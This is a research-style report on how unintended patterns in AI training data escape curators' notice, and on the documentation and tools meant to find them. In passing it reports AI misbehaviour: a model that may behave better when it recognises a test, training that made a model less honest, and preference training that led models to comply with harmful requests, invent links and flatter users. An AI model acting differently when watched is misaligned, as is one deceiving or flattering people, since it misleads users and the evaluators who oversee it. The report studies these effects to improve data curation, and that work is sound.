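Such cues matter because developers rely on tests to catch side effects before release, and a model could behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic found only modest changes in behaviour when it suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. Still, the case shows that curators can't always remove an incidental cue they've noticed.

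### Patterns that appear only when datasets are combined

Tülu 3's link between formal language and code comes from combining datasets. If every answer in a coding dataset contains code, the wording of a prompt can't predict whether its answer will contain code. The same is true of a conversation dataset in which no answer contains code.

In an invented example, a developer combines 100,000 coding prompts with 900,000 others. A formal word occurs in 2,000 of the coding prompts and 450 of the others. Each dataset's curators could run a careful statistical test on their own examples and find no link between the word and code. The word is also rare in the combined data, but it is a reliable cue for code there, since 2,000 of the 2,450 prompts that contain it (82%) lead to code, compared with 10% of all prompts.

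The people who choose the datasets and decide how much of each to use may be the only curators able to see such a pattern. Murray and colleagues warn that the combined data may not get its own audit. They base this warning on what they found in the data, and don't report how Ai2 or any other developer divides the work. Developers could screen the combined data before training, or look for unexpected behaviour afterwards.

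A pattern can also spread from one part of training to another. OpenAI's reward for its Nerdy personality affected answers in other styles, and some of the resulting text went into the data for a later model. Someone reading that text alone would have seen a whimsical metaphor and no sign of the reward that had made it common. Checking only the reward would not have been enough either, since OpenAI intended it to apply only to the Nerdy style. As with the owl numbers, a record of where the text came from would have made the connection easier to find.

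Anthropic's case involves a different kind of spread, from business tasks to honesty in general. Combining all the datasets and counting every word would not have shown curators that this would happen. Only tests of a trained model on subjects other than business revealed it.

### Which cases become public

All of these reports begin with behaviour that somebody noticed, and some behaviour is much easier to notice. People share an answer about software that mentions a goblin because it is funny, and staff can find others by searching for the word. A model that gives slightly worse advice to people who write informally would attract less attention, and no single word would reveal it. Investigators can use SURF to look for less conspicuous failures, but only after describing the kind of failure they want to find.

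Companies also decide what to publish and when. Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* reported that a document OpenAI had put online with the code for its programming tool included an instruction for GPT-5.5 never to mention goblins. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* reported that the company published its explanation after several days of public speculation. OpenAI might have published it anyway, but it had known about the Nerdy personality's role for weeks. Christoph Riedl, an academic interviewed by Northeastern University (2026), thinks the episode reveals a systemic problem with how developers reward models. If he is right, other rewards have probably had side effects that developers never explained publicly.

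Anthropic disclosed the business training under no such public pressure, as far as its account shows, but the disclosure takes up only a few sentences of a document more than 240 pages long. Anthropic's launch announcement calls honesty one of the new model's most prominent improvements and doesn't mention the training that had made the old model less honest. It refers readers to the system card for the full assessment, most of which the company carried out itself.

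Three accounts chosen in this way can't show how common side effects are, or whether most are harmless, like the goblins, or serious, like the dishonesty. They also contain little information about why people missed the patterns. OpenAI says its staff saw the first increase and were not alarmed. Neither of the other accounts records who read the examples before training, how many they read, or what they thought of them.

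## Interviews, documentation and what curators record

Reports on odd behaviour in released models rarely mention who read the training data or how closely. Interviews with curators fill part of this gap by recording how much time and money they had for checking, what their employers and reviewers rewarded, and what they found when they looked. But curators can't tell interviewers about patterns they never noticed.

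### Why checking data seldom pays

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 people who built AI systems for purposes such as diagnosing cancer, assessing loans and catching poachers. Of these, 23 worked mainly on projects in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in four African countries. The video interviews took place in 2020 and lasted about 75 minutes each.

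The title of "Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work" quotes an interviewee who worked on healthcare in India. Others described data work as slow and hard to get credit for, whereas publications about models helped people get jobs. Deadlines and small budgets left little time to improve the data. Clients expected high accuracy but were often unwilling to pay for good data, so some teams tuned their models to impress clients in demonstrations. 74% of the interviewees had to collect data from scratch, but university courses had mostly used small, clean datasets and had not covered how to design a labelling task.

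Nearly all the practitioners interviewed (92%) had experienced a *data cascade*, the researchers' term for a problem in the data that causes a chain of harmful effects later. Teams usually judged their data by how well the trained model scored, so faults could stay hidden until the system was in use, and some took two or three years to appear.

Most of these faults came from cameras that had moved, samples that left out important cases, or missing records, rather than from incidental cues, so the 92% doesn't estimate how often curators miss a cue. The interviews do support the explanation that nobody looked, because they describe people with good reasons to spend their time on something else. But the researchers did not compare well-funded projects with poorly funded ones, and many interviewees had problems even though they cared about data quality.

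Curators who set out to be unusually careful made similar complaints. Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, interviewed 30 people who had each built at least one dataset meant to be fair, for instance by representing many countries or paying workers properly. Lack of money and time affected every stage of their work. One curator called data "a second-class citizen" in machine learning research, and another spent two years downloading material by hand because the source did not allow automatic collection.

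Three of the 30 curators interviewed talked about trying to keep out spurious correlations. The interviewers had asked about fairness in general, so the other 27 may have thought about such correlations without mentioning them. Zhao and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to list and remove every one.

Peer reviewers can also direct curators' attention to the labels. According to Zhao and colleagues, reviewers may expect statistics on annotator agreement, and may distrust a dataset with low agreement even if the task is subjective. SNLI's makers reported very high agreement, but that did not reveal the cues in the hypotheses.

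### Divided responsibility

The people who know most about how the examples were produced often have no say over the dataset. Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2021) describe how companies that process data usually work with categories their clients set, and how their workers often defer to managers when in doubt. A worker who has written the same kind of false sentence forty times knows about the repetition, but may have no reason to mention it and nobody to tell.

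Some of the curators in Zhao and colleagues' study hired workers through outside companies that would not disclose who the workers were. One curator said the design of the company's platform prevented direct feedback from workers. A curator in this position could not easily ask workers how they had approached the task. If the company also withheld anonymous worker numbers, the curator could not check whether a few people had written most of the examples, a pattern that was a source of cues in OpenBookQA.

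Dataset builders may also consult subject experts too late. In one project that Sambasivan and colleagues describe, a team in India trained a model to predict where poachers would strike. Wildlife patrollers disputed its predictions once the model was in use, and most of the poaching attacks turned out to be missing from the data. The patrollers could have pointed this out earlier if someone had asked them.

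Within a team, concern about the data may depend on one person. Zhao and colleagues found that responsibility for fairness fell mostly on individuals who already cared about it, and one interviewee had never heard colleagues raise the subject. Looking for incidental cues could easily be left to individuals too, since these cues are less widely known and have no obvious victims.

### What curators find by looking

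Some curators do look for unintended patterns in their datasets, and recommend that others do the same. For *Building Better Datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) contacted 47 dataset creators and interviewed the 18 who agreed. They chose many of the creators because their datasets were highly cited or had helped to train well-known models. Most had worked at universities. Interviewees could choose to be named, and people who speak publicly about their own datasets may present their work as more careful than it was.

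Several interviewees urged others to inspect their data by hand. One of the makers of WorldStrat, a collection of satellite images, had found black bars in the pictures this way and traced them to a mismatch between two coordinate systems. Inspection should catch this kind of fault, because a black bar looks wrong even in a single image.

A team that filmed people assembling IKEA furniture worried that a model might recognise an action from the room it took place in, so they filmed different pieces of furniture in the same room and different people in each room. One of them explained that learning algorithms "pick up on the simplest signals they can". The team predicted the problem from knowing how models learn, rather than discovering it by reading examples. Their case shows that curators can sometimes foresee what a model will use, at least when the cue is as familiar as the background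 of a picture.

Most of the actors were computer science students, and only about a quarter were women. The team knew about the imbalance but couldn't afford to correct it. An existing program for locating people's joints did worse on the women in the videos than on the men.

Very large datasets are harder to inspect. Some of Orr and Crawford's interviewees admitted that they had not curated their datasets properly because of the labour involved. Paullada and colleagues point out that it is hard to know where to start looking in a dataset too large to read. They add that people found some of the most disturbing material in existing datasets simply by combing through them. But an offensive picture, like a black bar, is recognisable on its own, unlike most incidental cues.

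### The datasheet and similar forms

Electronic components come with a datasheet that lists their operating limits and test results. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar document for datasets, with about fifty questions in seven groups. The questions cover why the dataset exists, what it contains, how people collected and processed it, what it is suitable for, and how its owners will distribute and maintain it.

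The form is meant to tell users what they need to know before they choose a dataset, and to prompt creators to think about their own decisions. To encourage that reflection, Gebru and colleagues advise creators to read every question before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. Gebru and colleagues also oppose filling in the form automatically, because creators would then skip the reflection.

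Related forms of documentation include data statements, which record details of language data such as who the speakers were and which variety of a language they used. Dataset nutrition labels, modelled on food labels, summarise a dataset's contents and warn about restrictions or possible harms. Google has used data cards, a shorter version of the datasheet.

The table sorts some of the datasheet's questions, in shortened form, by whether they could bring out a cue in a dataset like SNLI.

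| Question | Likely answer | Could it bring out a cue? |
|---|---|---|
| Does each example have a label? | The three labels and their meanings | No, it records the design |
| Who collected the data, and what did they earn? | The number of workers and their pay | Rarely, though it might prompt a check for very productive writers |
| What procedures did you use, and how did you validate them? | The instructions, the worked example and the label agreement | Not directly, but a later reader could compare the instructions with the data |
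| Are there errors, noise or redundancies? | Disputed labels and duplicate pairs | Yes, if the curator counts repeated phrases as well as exact copies |
| Is the dataset a representative sample of a larger set? | The captions are a sample, but the hypotheses are new | Only where there is a larger set to compare |
| Does it identify groups of people, and in what proportions? | Probably no | It calls for a count, but only of people |
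| Did you keep the raw data? | Yes or no, with a link | Later, if someone compares the deleted examples with the rest |
| Could the contents or the collection method affect future uses? | Problems the team already knows about | Yes, but only if the curator suspects something |

Most of the remaining questions deal with consent, licences, privacy and maintenance. None concerns how the features of the examples relate to their labels, so a curator could answer them all fully and honestly without counting how often any word appears in the data.

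Answers to a datasheet's questions can still help after something has gone wrong. One team studied by Sambasivan and colleagues took very detailed field notes while collecting data in a Nordic ocean. When a problem appeared later, the recorded time of a lunch break helped them save a large part of the dataset. The datasheet's questions about collection also cover software, so a thorough answer for machine-written text would name the model and give its instructions, which would be more useful than the data if the dataset were numbers written by a model with a preference for owls.

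If a dataset's creators don't record how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, other people usually can't find out later. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020) adapts the datasheet questionnaire for machine translation so that an expert can fill it in for somebody else's dataset. It leaves out the questions about who collected the data and when, and the whole section on cleaning and labelling, because an outsider probably wouldn't know the answers.

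Published descriptions can also omit a detail that turns out to matter. Paullada and colleagues recount how researchers tried to rebuild ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by following its documented procedure. The new version had different statistical properties, mostly because the two teams had used different methods to combine several annotators' judgments into one label.

### Whether a datasheet helps people notice problems

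In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) tested whether a datasheet helps the people who read it. Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers a request from an imaginary chain of jewellery shops that wanted to recognise thieves and suspicious behaviour on camera. Boyd also gave them 171 photographs of faces as a sample of possible training data, picked so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared to be white. Eleven engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet.

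The engineers thought aloud for about 25 minutes while they planned what to do. Boyd then asked them increasingly direct questions, ending with whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

| When the engineer first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet (11) | Without (12) |
|---|---|---|
| While reading the datasheet | 4 | – |
| While reading the shops' request | 2 | 3 |
| While looking at the photographs | 1 | 1 |
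| Only in the interview | 3 | 8 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an issue without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one. If the datasheet had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about 15% of the time, so this is weak evidence that datasheets help. The one engineer who never raised an issue was also the only one who had a datasheet and didn't read it.

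The datasheet described two of the problems. The source of the photographs was heavily male and white, and the people in them might not have agreed to their use. The experiment therefore tested whether readers notice a written warning, not whether writing a datasheet helps a curator discover something new.

The imbalance was easy to see in the 171 photographs, but only one person in each group first raised an issue while looking at them. Eight people in the group without a datasheet mentioned an issue only when Boyd interviewed them, five of them in answer to the direct question. They evidently knew about such issues but had not connected them with the task or had not thought them worth mentioning. The experiment took place in July 2020, during widespread protests about race and policing, which may have made engineers in both groups more alert than usual.

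In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) asked 14 employees of a large technology company to answer the datasheet's questions about a dataset they had recently worked with, and interviewed them before and after.

The employees thought documentation was useful, mainly for finding datasets and helping new colleagues. But they thought more about whether they had permission to use a dataset than about what might go wrong if they did. They did not connect the form's questions with the harms it is supposed to prevent. They also found it hard to judge what someone unfamiliar with the dataset would need to know, a difficulty that resembles the curse of knowledge. When they couldn't answer a question, they usually didn't ask for help.

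Heger and colleagues caution that their study did not evaluate datasheets. They supplied every question in one document, without the usual advice about when to answer each one, and people might reflect more if they saw the questions while building a dataset. Still, the study gives little reason to expect that general questions will lead curators to discover an unintended cue.

The employees also wanted software to fill in as much of the documentation as possible, which conflicts with Gebru and colleagues' wish to make people think. People are better at explaining why a dataset exists, but the employees have a good case for automating the documentation of incidental cues, because a program is much better at counting how often each word appears with each label.

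Curators may also leave known problems out of the documentation. One of Orr and Crawford's interviewees believed that anyone who describes a dataset's flaws in a paper is "going to get rejected more often", because reviewers copy those flaws into their reviews. Fear of legal trouble may have a similar effect. When Gebru and colleagues tested an early version of their form with product teams, the teams tended to skip the legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in one section.

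### Asking for a test result

One argument that forms can't solve the problem is that people can record only what they know. If SNLI's makers had completed a datasheet in 2015, they could have described the workers, the captions, the instructions and the agreement between annotators, as they did in their paper. They would not have mentioned that "not" predicts contradiction, because as far as anyone can tell from that paper, they didn't know. A complete datasheet might even reassure users who assume that somebody has looked for such patterns, although Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet isn't proof of what a dataset contains.

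The argument is sound for questions that ask for a description, but a form can also require a measurement. Poliak and colleagues recommended that future reports on inference datasets include the accuracy of a model that is given only the hypothesis. A curator can train that model and record its score without suspecting a problem. For SNLI, the score would have been about twice that of always giving the most common label, a gap that is hard to overlook.

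A compulsory test could also make it less risky for teams to be honest. Reviewers may hold it against a team if it alone volunteers that its labels are partly predictable from half the input. When every team has to publish the figure, reviewers can compare datasets, and omitting the figure looks worse than reporting a mediocre one.

A fixed test finds only the kind of cue it was designed to find. Curators ran nine baselines on the story cloze dataset and still missed the difference between right and wrong endings. Those who built the argument dataset had a revealing result but misinterpreted it. Curators might also delete examples until the score looks acceptable, which can create new cues.

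Post-training data is harder to check because the desired response is often a long piece of text rather than one of three labels. A form would have to specify something else to predict, such as which source dataset a prompt came from or whether its answer contains code, and someone would have to choose that target to suit the data. No count or baseline of this sort would have predicted that training on old names for birds would change a model's answers about other subjects. To detect effects like that, the form would have to require tests of a trained model.

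The datasheet includes no such test, but Gebru and colleagues expect people to adapt it. For instance, *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes a few extra questions about security. Someone could just as easily add a line for a partial-input result. But IASSIST's *Data Sheets in Practice* (2024) notes that using these templates is voluntary, so an extra line would mostly reach curators who were already willing to check.

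Legal requirements could reach the others, but the main one so far has a different aim. In July 2025 the European Commission published a template that developers of general-purpose models must use to summarise their training content for the public. It covers the data's types and main sources and some aspects of its processing, such as how the developer respected copyright and removed illegal material. A developer can complete it without testing whether some feature of the data predicts the desired response.

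## Trials of tools that show curators what a model can use

A fixed test finds only the kind of cue it was designed for, so researchers have also built tools that search a dataset, or a model trained on it, for patterns that nobody has named in advance. Such a tool helps only if it finds cues that models use, the curator can understand what it found, and the curator then fixes the data. Developers usually test whether the tool finds such cues, but few recruit users, and those who do tend to end the study before anyone changes a dataset.

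### Filters that give no explanation

Adversarial filtering trains simple classifiers on parts of a dataset and deletes the examples they most often get right, on the theory that these probably contain shortcuts. Dataset cartography trains a model and sorts the examples, without deleting any, by how confident the model was in the right label during training and how much that confidence varied.

Neither method identifies the feature that the easy examples share. A curator who removes thousands of easy contradictions doesn't learn that many contained "not", and so can't tell the next group of writers what to avoid. Arunkumar, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Time Visual Feedback to Guide Benchmark Creation*, add that deleting examples wastes the money spent on writing them.

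### Asking a language model for the difference

Some tools describe a dataset's patterns in words, which gives the curator something to check. Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues developed this approach in 2022 and 2023, using language models to propose statements that are true more often of one collection of texts than of another. The approach suits preference data because each pair already has a chosen and a rejected answer. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025), language models described the kind of person who would prefer each answer, and the researchers compared the words in those descriptions. For one dataset, "meticulous" was typical of the descriptions for chosen answers, and "concise" was typical of those for rejected answers. A curator could infer that the annotators had favoured longer answers.

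A language model can also overlook patterns in a large collection. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) hid ten texts with odd combinations of features, such as Croatian with many emojis or baseball rules with slang, among 990 ordinary ones. They then asked a language model for up to ten correlations between unrelated features. When they shuffled the texts and asked again, the model found the hidden combinations on some runs and missed them on others. They mostly used a cheap model from 2025, and a current one might be more consistent. But a curator who ran the search only once couldn't tell what it had missed.

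### How a sparse autoencoder turns text into features

As a language model reads, it represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers. Single numbers in the list rarely mean anything clear, because the model spreads each idea over many of them. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that converts the list into a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero:

a = σ(Wx + b)

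x̂ = Va + c

Here x is the model's list, a is the longer list, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from a. The function σ acts on each entry separately. Training adjusts W, b, V and c to make x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping few entries of a active. Because only a few entries can be active at once, each tends to respond to one recognisable idea, such as dogs. Researchers call these entries *features*.

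The features start without labels. To label one, a program gives a language model ten phrases that activate the feature and ten that don't, and prompts it to describe what the first ten have in common. Jiang and colleagues used an existing autoencoder attached to Llama 3.3 70B, with 65,536 features, 61,521 of which had labels. They used Llama only to process text, not to generate it, so the method works on text from any source.

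Suppose a mathematics problem contains the words "Tom owes 3x dollars". The table shows how strongly four features might respond to each word. (The figures are invented.)

| Feature | Tom | owes | 3x | dollars | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's name | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Money | 0 | 2.1 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Mathematical notation | 0 | 0 | 4.2 | 0.3 | 4.2 |
| Dogs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

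The last column holds the highest value in each row. If the program then records only whether each feature is present, every text gets a checklist of about 60,000 properties that no curator had to think of. To compare two datasets, the program subtracts the frequency of each feature in one from its frequency in the other.

To find cues within a dataset, it looks for pairs of features that occur together more often than chance would predict. The measure is a version of the pointwise mutual information that Gururangan and colleagues used for words and labels, rescaled so that 0 means unrelated and 1 means always together:

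NPMI(i, j) = PMI(i, j) / (−log p(i, j))

Suppose that in 10,000 examples, one feature occurs in 500 prompts, another occurs in 400 answers, and both occur in 300 examples. If the features were unrelated, about 20 examples would have both. The NPMI for this pair is about 0.77.

The 61,521 features form nearly two billion pairs, and many of the strongest are trivial, such as dogs with pets. Jiang and colleagues therefore discard pairs whose labels have similar meanings. In the test with ten hidden texts, this method recovered the combinations that the language model had only sometimes found. A person still has to read the texts behind the remaining pairs and decide which pairs matter.

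### A phrase in Tülu 3's mathematics data

Jiang and colleagues applied the method to 10,000 examples from the first stage of Tülu 3's post-training. Features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX in the prompts tended to occur with a feature for hope in the answers. They looked into this puzzling link and found mathematics answers containing "I hope it is correct". The output of the language model they used for comparison had not included this pattern.

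They then wrote new prompts that varied in five ways. Tülu 3 tended to use the phrase for problems that had several parts and involved a character, including some coding problems. Meta's own post-trained version of Llama 3.1 never used it. Murray and colleagues' retraining experiment confirms that the data caused the pattern.

The tool therefore found a real pattern, and its users understood it well enough to predict new cases. Jiang and colleagues traced the phrase to a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the data, so it wouldn't have surprised whoever wrote that instruction. It's unclear whether anyone wanted Tülu 3 to learn the phrase.

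A sparse autoencoder can show only what its features cover. Jiang and colleagues suggest that about 4,000 features in the autoencoder they used had no labels because Goodfire, which made it, had removed many features related to harmful content. A curator looking for a cue involving such content might need a different autoencoder. In a separate test, which used the features to search for texts by their properties, they worked best on text similar to the chat logs used to train the autoencoder.

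### Predicting what preference training will amplify

Goodfire's researchers have since used such features to predict the effects of a preference dataset before training on it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 pairs used to train the OLMo models. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the results. In its own account, *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company invites developers to sign up for Silico, a product that includes these techniques.

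Direct preference optimization makes a model more likely to write answers like the chosen ones, so if a feature appears more often in chosen answers than in rejected ones, the trained model should show more of it. The program looks for such features. Single features can be very narrow, so it first groups those that tend to occur together. It also groups the pairs by the topic of their answers. For each group of pairs, it measures how much more often each group of features appears on the chosen side. It then subtracts the same figure for the rest of the dataset to remove general differences, such as chosen answers being longer.

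A second version starts with the prompts and compares the chosen and rejected answers for one kind of request. In both versions, a language model describes each group, and a person browses the groups and their examples.

To check the predictions, the team trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci. The model answered prompts from Dolci before and after the preference training, and the team measured how much each group of features had changed. For the first version, the predicted changes accounted for about 90% of the variation between groups in how much they actually changed (R² = 0.9). For the second, they accounted for 58% (R² = 0.58).

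An R² of 0.9 doesn't mean the tool identifies nine out of ten side effects, because the same features measured both the prediction and the outcome, and a change they can't express would be missing from both. The test prompts came from the dataset itself, so the figure is weak evidence about effects on unrelated subjects, such as those the old bird names caused. A good match is also partly expected, since the training directly rewards the differences that the program counts.

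The specific findings are more useful to a curator than the overall figure. In some pairs, the prompt presented a harmful request as fiction, and the chosen answer complied while the rejected one refused. After training on Dolci, models complied with harmful requests more often. They also refused fewer harmless requests, which was an improvement.

In another group, the prompts asked for resources on sensitive subjects. The trained model gave many more links in reply to such prompts, and nearly all the links were invented. The model also learned to flatter people who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, although its general tendency to flatter hardly changed. Another group of prompts asked for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish with the smell. The chosen answers described this vividly, while the rejected ones politely declined.

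Anyone who read one of the fish stories would notice the pattern, so it most likely stayed in the data because nobody happened to read one. Groups like this often make up about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs, so a random sample of 200 pairs would probably miss any given group.

### Removing what the tool finds

Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways to stop a model learning an unwanted trait. They could filter the data, shift the model's internal state during training, or add a prompt that openly asked for the trait, so that the model had less reason to adopt it in general. They could also change the reward:

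new reward = old reward − λs

Here s is a score for how strongly an answer shows the trait, and λ sets the strength of the correction.

Goodfire first tried these methods on planted traits, including a habit of mentioning goblins. To plant the habit, the team rewrote the answers to 5% of the fine-tuning prompts and created new pairs for 5% of the preference prompts. The model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers, and all four methods greatly reduced this. Goodfire presents the test as proof that the tool can both find and remove a known fault. The evidence for finding is weaker than the evidence for removal, because the team already knew about the goblins and built its detector from examples of the trait. A blind test, in which one team plants a trait and another has to find it, would be better evidence of discovery.

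Results for the natural faults were mixed. Across four models, changing the reward did the most to restore refusals of harmful requests, and it kept much of the improvement on general tests. But when the team targeted one kind of formatting, such as bold text, other kinds, such as tables and emojis, usually declined too. Of four narrow habits, including the flattery about physics and the fan fiction, only the invented links fell by a statistically clear amount, and they were still more common than before the preference training.

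The fan fiction example shows why editing one dataset may not be enough. The team deleted matching examples from the preference data, but the model still became more willing to write such stories. They later found many more in the data for the earlier fine-tuning stage. A curator responsible only for the preference data could have removed every such story from it without solving the problem.

The team had more success strengthening a trait on purpose. To make the model more playful, they used *persona vectors*, a technique that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. It averages the model's internal numbers over answers that show a trait, does the same for answers that don't, and subtracts one average from the other. The result can be used to score new text for that trait. Unlike a search through thousands of features, this method requires someone to name the trait first.

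### Rules that a program can run

UNMASK, the program that Ravuru and Srivastava used to test which patterns a classifier relies on, also finds the patterns. A language model reads batches of examples with the labels hidden and proposes surface patterns, writing each as a rule, a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The program removes duplicates, repairs faulty code, and tests each rule's link to the labels on one part of the data. It keeps only the rules whose link also appears in the other part.

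UNMASK can find patterns that a count of single words misses. In a set of internet comments labelled for toxicity, the ten most informative words were all insults, which a toxicity detector should use. UNMASK's rules instead picked out mentions of six of the eight groups of people that human annotators had marked in the data. A model that used those mentions could label a harmless comment about a group as toxic.

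The program can also use its rules to rebalance training. With rebalancing, an older classifier's accuracy on a test designed to defeat word-matching rose by 12.6 percentage points to 65%. A newer classifier started at 74% and gained about four points.

The rules can't describe a topic or a writing style. In one part of a preference dataset, none of 95 proposed rules passed the statistical tests, and Ravuru and Srivastava couldn't tell whether the data was clean or contained cues that the rules can't express. They also didn't test whether curators would understand the rules or act on them. A rule about sentence length is easy to read, but someone still has to decide whether the pattern is a fault in the dataset or part of the task.

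### Forecasting misbehaviour

Other researchers try to predict the trained model's behaviour directly instead of searching for cues. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) introduces a test with 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. A forecaster gets one of each and estimates the probability that training the model on the dataset will significantly increase the misbehaviour. The paper's forecaster performs well above chance without running the model, which is consistent with GPT-5.6 Sol guessing side effects better than human researchers do.

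A curator could use such a forecast to decide which datasets to examine or leave out. But a probability doesn't identify the examples responsible, and the forecast covers only the misbehaviour someone asks about. A forecast for the bird names, for example, would not cover "writes as if in the nineteenth century" unless someone had listed it.

All these tools start from the data's content. Egan and colleagues had to look for a teacher's preference in the weight changes of trained models, because the numbers in the training data had no readable trace of it.

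### Explanations and cues that nobody suspects

Some tools explain a trained model's decisions instead of searching its data. One kind highlights the parts of an image that most affected the model's answer. Another measures how much the answer depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes. A third lists the training images that most influenced the answer.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether these explanations expose a cue. They trained some image models to rely on a planted hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and trained others that ignored these cues.

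In tests without human users, highlighting usually picked out the tag if the image contained one, but it also tended to do so when the model wasn't using the tag. On X-rays of hands, the team scored how closely each highlighted image matched an ideal one that marked only the tag, with 1 for a perfect match. Four highlighting methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for the faulty model, but also 0.46 to 0.61 for the sound one. None of them reliably revealed the blur.

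The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge models that identify dog breeds. Only some participants received a warning about possible cues. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
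|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Highlighted images | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and the concept scores clearly rejected the faulty model. The scores could reveal the cue only because someone had made it one of the concepts to test. Radiologists searching lung scans also did far better when they had a list of what to look for.

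Explanations were of some use to people who had no warning. Highlighting and concept scores each lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, while the sound model's stayed at 4. The explanations seem to have made people more doubtful without showing them what was wrong. But the medians are coarse, and some are hard to explain. For instance, among people who saw only predictions, the warning lowered the median rating of the sound model but not of the faulty one.

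*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It proposes a score for comparing different kinds of explanation methods. A good score would show that an explanation contains a trace of the cue, but Adebayo and colleagues tested what people do with such traces.

A curator who suspects a visible cue can test it more simply by moving or removing it, as Jia and Wu did with their planted scores.

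### Grouping a model's mistakes

Another kind of tool gathers images that a model gets wrong and sorts them into groups that look alike. A developer might see twenty photographs of missed stop signs, notice snow in most of them, and conclude that the model does badly in snow. Earlier evaluations mostly tested whether people could describe such groups. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) also tested whether the descriptions were true.

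Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 images and described where they thought a model was failing. The model was meant to detect five kinds of object, including giraffes and broccoli. Some groups came from two tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of the model's mistakes. Nobody told the students which groups were which.

The researchers looked for new images that matched each description and found enough for 136 of the 180. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that kind of object.

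| Source of the images | Descriptions that were correct | Average number of the 20 images that fitted the description |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino gave a clear improvement. PlaneSpot's smaller advantage could have been due to chance, even though students found its groups just as easy to describe.

Descriptions were no more likely to be correct when they fitted most of the images in a group. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% across all the groups from the two tools. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the tools look for mistakes. A group may consist of the few snowy photographs the model got wrong and leave out the many it got right. Someone who saw only the group would blame the snow and might spend money collecting unnecessary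 photographs.

The students also disagreed with one another. Three of them saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups from the tools, such as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, they gave three different answers. A team could treat these different answers as ideas to test. Several students wanted to look up more images to check their descriptions, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that future tools should help users find examples that contradict their ideas.

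The method also depends on the model making mistakes. This makes it less useful for curators of training data, because a model that uses a shortcut makes few mistakes on a test set with the same cue. The study ended with the descriptions, so it can't show whether the students would have fixed the right thing.

### Feedback while people write

Arunkumar and colleagues came closest to testing whether people fix the data. Their system, VAIDA, recreated the SNLI writing task and gave writers feedback before they submitted a sentence. Seven circles showed red, yellow or green for problems such as repeated phrases, too much overlap with the premise, or words that gave away the label. Writers could see an explanation of each problem, revise the sentence themselves, or let the program replace its most influential word.

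The trial had 23 writers and 8 reviewers, drawn from students, software developers and testing managers. They used several versions of the system in random order, including one without feedback. Both groups found the full system less demanding and less frustrating than the version without feedback. Overall, the level of artifacts in the sentences fell by 45.8%.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the same quality index was used for both the feedback and the measurement. Writers who changed a sentence until its circles turned green were bound to score better, whether or not a model would have used the cues they removed. The same five researchers had designed the index in an earlier paper.

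Two other results are more independent. Language models did worse on sentences written with the coloured signals, and BERT's performance fell by about 21%. This suggests that the sentences contained fewer of the cues the models had learned from SNLI, although models also fail on oddly worded or mislabelled sentences. The largest falls came after reviewers had used a program that alters sentences to fool models, so they are weak evidence about the writers.

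The writers' comments are better evidence of understanding. When they were asked afterwards what high quality meant, they mentioned keeping sentence length similar across labels, spreading modifiers across labels, and using phrases like "not bad". These are sensible remedies for the cues that outsiders took three years to report in SNLI, and the writers thought of them in a short session.

Each writer wrote only three sentences with each version of the system, for a total of 69 per version, and had 15 minutes with the full system but 10 with the version that gave no feedback. Before the trial, three experts predicted that people would need to work on 50 to 60 examples to use all the features together. In a smaller follow-up, writers who had produced about 50 examples relied less on the automatic corrections, which suggests they were learning to avoid the problems themselves.

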